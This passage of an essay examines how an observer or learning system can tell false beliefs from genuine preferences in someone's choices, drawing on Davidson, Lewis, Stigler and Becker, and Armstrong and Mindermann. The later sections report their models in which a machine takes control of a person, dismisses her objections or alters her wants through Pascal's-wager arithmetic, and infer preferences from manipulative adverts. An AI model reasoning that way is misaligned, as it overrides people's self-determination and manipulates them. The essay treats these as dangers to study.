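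Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. A player calls her opponent's bet with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want his money and judge from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he does. Suppose calling gives her a reward of 1 if she gets the outcome she wants and −1 if she doesn't, and folding gives her 0. If she wants to win and thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, her expected reward from calling is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if she wants to lose and thinks she has a 10% chance of winning.

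They suggest that an observer who could read the player's decision procedure might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's behaviour. The observer would still have to know what each part of the procedure represented, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

Choosing the simplest account can help when a single false belief replaces many separate preferences, as with the simulated driver who overlooked ice. At the junction, however, the simplest account is the least plausible. It combines accurate beliefs with a wish to avoid the café and needs only one number, −3.47. The other two accounts each need two numbers, one for the café and one for either a liking for the left road or a mistaken belief.

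### How priors decide

Suppose 80% of people prefer shop A to shop B, but 30% don't know the way to A. Everyone knows the way to B, and people go to their favourite shop if they know how to get there. An observer sees someone walk to B.

If ignorance and taste are independent, 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of people go to B because they don't know the way to A, and 20% go because they prefer B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that ignorance explains this person's choice is

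0.24 / (0.24 + 0.20) = 0.55

If only 10% of people don't know the way, the probability falls to 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29. Ignorance is the more likely explanation only if more than 25% of people don't know the way. Seeing her walk to B every day for a year would not change either probability, unless she had chances to learn the way to A.

The observer needs to know how common ignorance is among people who would prefer A. These people have more reason to learn the way there, so perhaps only 15% of them don't know it, compared with 90% of those who prefer B. The overall rate of ignorance is still 30%, but the probability that ignorance explains the walk to B falls from 0.55 to 0.38.

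The observer cannot get these priors just by counting customers. In the original example, 80% of people prefer A and 70% know the way there, so 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% go to A. An observer who assumed that everyone knew the way would conclude that only 56% prefer A. The observer could estimate how popular A is by asking people who know both routes, and estimate how many people don't know the way by testing their knowledge. A general prior that beliefs are usually accurate, such as the one that Wei and colleagues use, is a poor substitute for measuring how many people know the way to A.

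### What charity and humanity recommend

Philosophers study a broader form of this problem, called *radical interpretation*, in which an interpreter works out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch. Donald Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter cannot start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out the beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together.

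Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should look for a theory that makes the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. This principle supports two explanations of why the person walks to shop B. If her beliefs are true, she knows the way to A and has an unusual taste. If she shares the taste of an interpreter who prefers A, she probably doesn't know the way. The principle concerns her beliefs as a whole, so she could be right about nearly everything and still be wrong about the way to A.

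In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects even to the general presumption that people's beliefs are mostly true. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed this, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world would not arise. He would attribute perceptual states to a person before attributing beliefs.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) proposes a version of the principle of charity that allows for understandable mistakes. The interpreter should attribute to the other person the beliefs he himself would have formed from that person's evidence, including any mistaken ones. He should also assume that they share basic values, so that their desires differ mainly because their beliefs do. A separate "rationalization principle" requires the person's behaviour to have the highest expected utility, given the attributed beliefs and desires.

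Lewis's version is more useful in the shop example because an observer who applies it has to find out what the person has seen. She probably doesn't know the way to A if she has never been down the street that leads there, but if she walks past A every morning, she probably prefers B.

In a 1973 paper, Richard Grandy proposed a similar rule, the *principle of humanity*. Under this principle, an interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires to a person so that the relations between her beliefs, her desires and the world are as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. A mistake the interpreter would have made in her place is then a better explanation of her behavior than knowledge she had no way of getting.

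Both principles work less well for tastes, which can differ between people who have seen the same things. Lewis accepts this and asks only for approximate similarity, since someone may have been brought up to like raw eel. An observer with unusual tastes or habits of reasoning would also be a poor model for other people. Lewis writes in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". For the shops, this suggests using evidence about people in general, not just about one customer and one observer.

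Lewis expected the right principles to leave little ambiguity. If someone proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied all the known principles perfectly, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". But he was asking what makes an interpretation correct, and he imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about the person, which is far more than a learner knows from a record of someone's walks.

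In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even Lewis's ideal interpreter would fail if he relied on existing decision theories. Lewis and Davidson used Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which people rank the ways the world could turn out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that these rankings determine only the product of probability and utility.

For example, suppose exactly one of three events will happen, one bad and two good. One person gives the bad event a probability of 50% and a utility of −1, and each good event a probability of 25% and a utility of 1. Another gives the bad event a probability of 25% and a utility of −2, and each good event a probability of 37.5% and a utility of 0.67. For each event, probability times utility is the same for both people, and in Jeffrey's theory they would rank every piece of news about the events in the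 same order. Yet the first person thinks the bad event is more likely than either good one, and the second thinks it is less likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that theories which avoid this ambiguity either assume that preferences meet conditions real people's don't, or require information that the interpreter could not get from physical facts alone.

### Judging by predictions, or assuming similar tastes

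An observer who takes Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* treats a person as a rational agent, attributes to her the beliefs and desires she ought to have in her situation, and uses them to predict what she will do. Both explanations of the walk to B predict that she will go there again tomorrow, so the observer cannot yet use this method to choose between them.

Dennett's view belongs to a wider debate about whether interpretation has a unique right answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thesis that it never does. Even if that thesis is true, the two explanations of her walk to B still differ, because they predict different behavior if someone shows her the way to A. The intentional stance therefore gives the observer a reason to run that test, but it doesn't help the observer decide what to do before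 the result is in.

Economists have a rule against explaining behaviour by unusual preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They say economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, including differences in people's skills and the cost of their time. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to practice, which makes each hour of listening more rewarding, rather than to a change in taste.

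When someone goes to B, their approach suggests looking for something that makes going to A harder for her, such as a longer walk or not knowing the way. This is good advice for a researcher, because "she just likes B" ends the investigation. But a learner that applied it literally would infer a hidden obstacle for everyone who goes to B, even though 45% of them prefer B in the first version of the example. Unseen obstacles and skills can also be adjusted to fit almost any behaviour, just as tastes can.

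Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly and say economists should judge it by how useful its results are. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, points out that economics cannot do without tastes, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

### What each mistake costs

The more likely explanation is not always the best one to act on. Suppose an assistant can take the person to either shop, and her favourite is worth 4 more to her than the other. The assistant could also tell her the way to A, which takes up 0.2 of her time, and let her choose. The table shows the average loss on one trip, compared with going straight to her favourite.

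| What the assistant does | If 30% of people don't know the way | If 10% don't know the way |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her to B, as usual | 2.18 | 1.14 |
| Takes her to A | 1.82 | 2.86 |
| Tells her the way, if everyone listens | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tells her the way, if half of people listen | 1.29 | 0.77 |

Telling her is the best option in both columns, even if half of people ignore what they are told. If the assistant has to choose for her, it should go with the more likely explanation, because the two mistakes are equally bad on a single trip.

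Over many trips, the two mistakes can lead to very different losses. Someone who prefers B will probably object the first time the assistant takes her to A, so she loses 4 only once. Someone who would prefer A but doesn't know how to get there has no reason to object when the assistant keeps taking her to B, so over a hundred trips she loses 400. A false belief can therefore be worth testing for even when it is the less likely explanation.

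This reasoning assumes that she can refuse and that the assistant treats her refusal as evidence of what she wants. An assistant that is confident she is mistaken could dismiss her objection as another mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the danger with a simple model in which a machine can either leave a person alone or make her follow the policy that is best for the reward it has inferred. If it has inferred her reward correctly and she ever makes mistakes, taking control always scores higher. They acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination, so it has no penalty for taking control.

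In other cases, the two explanations lead to opposite policies. Stigler and Becker argue that someone who uses heroin and accurately foresees the harm would be worse off if others stopped her. If she wrongly expects to be able to quit whenever she likes, stopping her might make her better off. A record of her drug use may not show which explanation is true.

### Staying uncertain

A learner can choose the action with the best average result across both explanations, as in the table. This is safer than treating the likelier explanation as certain, but the average still depends on the priors, and more observations of the same behaviour may never change them. Averaging also requires the learner to compare the size of the rewards under different explanations.

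An unlikely explanation with very large rewards can then dominate the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can change what a person wants. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to the idea that the new wants would count as her real ones. Satisfying her present wants would be worth at most 10. The new wants are so easy to satisfy that doing so would be worth 500, and by the standard of her present wants the result would still be worth 6. The average value of changing her is

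0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94

This is more than 10, so the machine changes what she wants, even though it calculates a 99% chance that the change makes her worse off. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

### Asking

Asking a person about her choice can provide evidence that watching her behavior cannot. Suppose the observer asks the person who walks to B whether she would go to A if she knew the way, and people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time. If 30% of people don't know the way, a "yes" raises the probability that ignorance explains her choice from 55% to 92%, and a "no" lowers it to 12%.

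Answers about beliefs may be easier to interpret than answers about wants. One of Lewis's principles is that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a reason to deceive or keep a secret. He thought there should be a similar principle for desires, but did not quite see how to state it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. People may also be wrong about what they would choose in a situation they have never faced.

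An observer who asks a person what she knows should avoid giving away the answer. The observer can test her knowledge by asking, "Which shops can you get to from here?" Asking "Do you know the path to A behind the church?" would reveal that the path exists, so her later behaviour would no longer show what she would have done without the question.

### Telling her and watching for a change

Telling someone the facts can help her as well as test whether ignorance explains her choice. If she carries on as before, the evidence against ignorance is stronger when more people take in and believe what they are told. Suppose 30% of people don't know the way to A, and the probability that ignorance explains why a particular person usually goes to B is 55%. The observer tells her the way to A, but she still goes to B. If half of people take in and believe the directions, the probability falls only to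 38%. If 90% do, it falls to 11%. Repeating the directions adds little evidence if the people who ignored them the first time ignore them again.

She may have ignored the directions because she was busy, didn't trust the person who gave them, or had no interest in A. The observer could check for inattention by asking her to repeat the directions, and for distrust by showing her the path.

She may also listen and then forget. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people whose odd behaviour comes from false beliefs caused by imperfect memory. She might go to A the day after hearing about it and be back at B a month later, which could look as if she tried A and didn't like it. A reminder would help to distinguish forgetting from dislike. *More Than Irrational* assumes that the person knows the underlying dynamics of the problem, so its model does not cover someone who never learnt how the environment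 works.

A visit to A is not conclusive either. Suppose half of the people who went to B out of ignorance go to A once they are told the way, and a fifth of those who prefer B try A once out of curiosity. If she visits A once, the probability that ignorance explained her earlier choice is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75%. Later visits would be better evidence, because curiosity wears off.

By then, however, she may have learnt to like A by visiting it several times, as people often learn to like good music. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes stayed the same and that she became better at enjoying A. Others would say that her tastes changed. An observer who wants to know what she preferred before those visits should give more weight to her first choice after she learnt the way than to her habits a year later.

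Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system can show people manipulative adverts, observe that they buy the product and infer that they really like it. An informative advert could produce the same sales by correcting a false belief. To tell the two cases apart, the system would have to determine whether the advert changed people's beliefs or their preferences.
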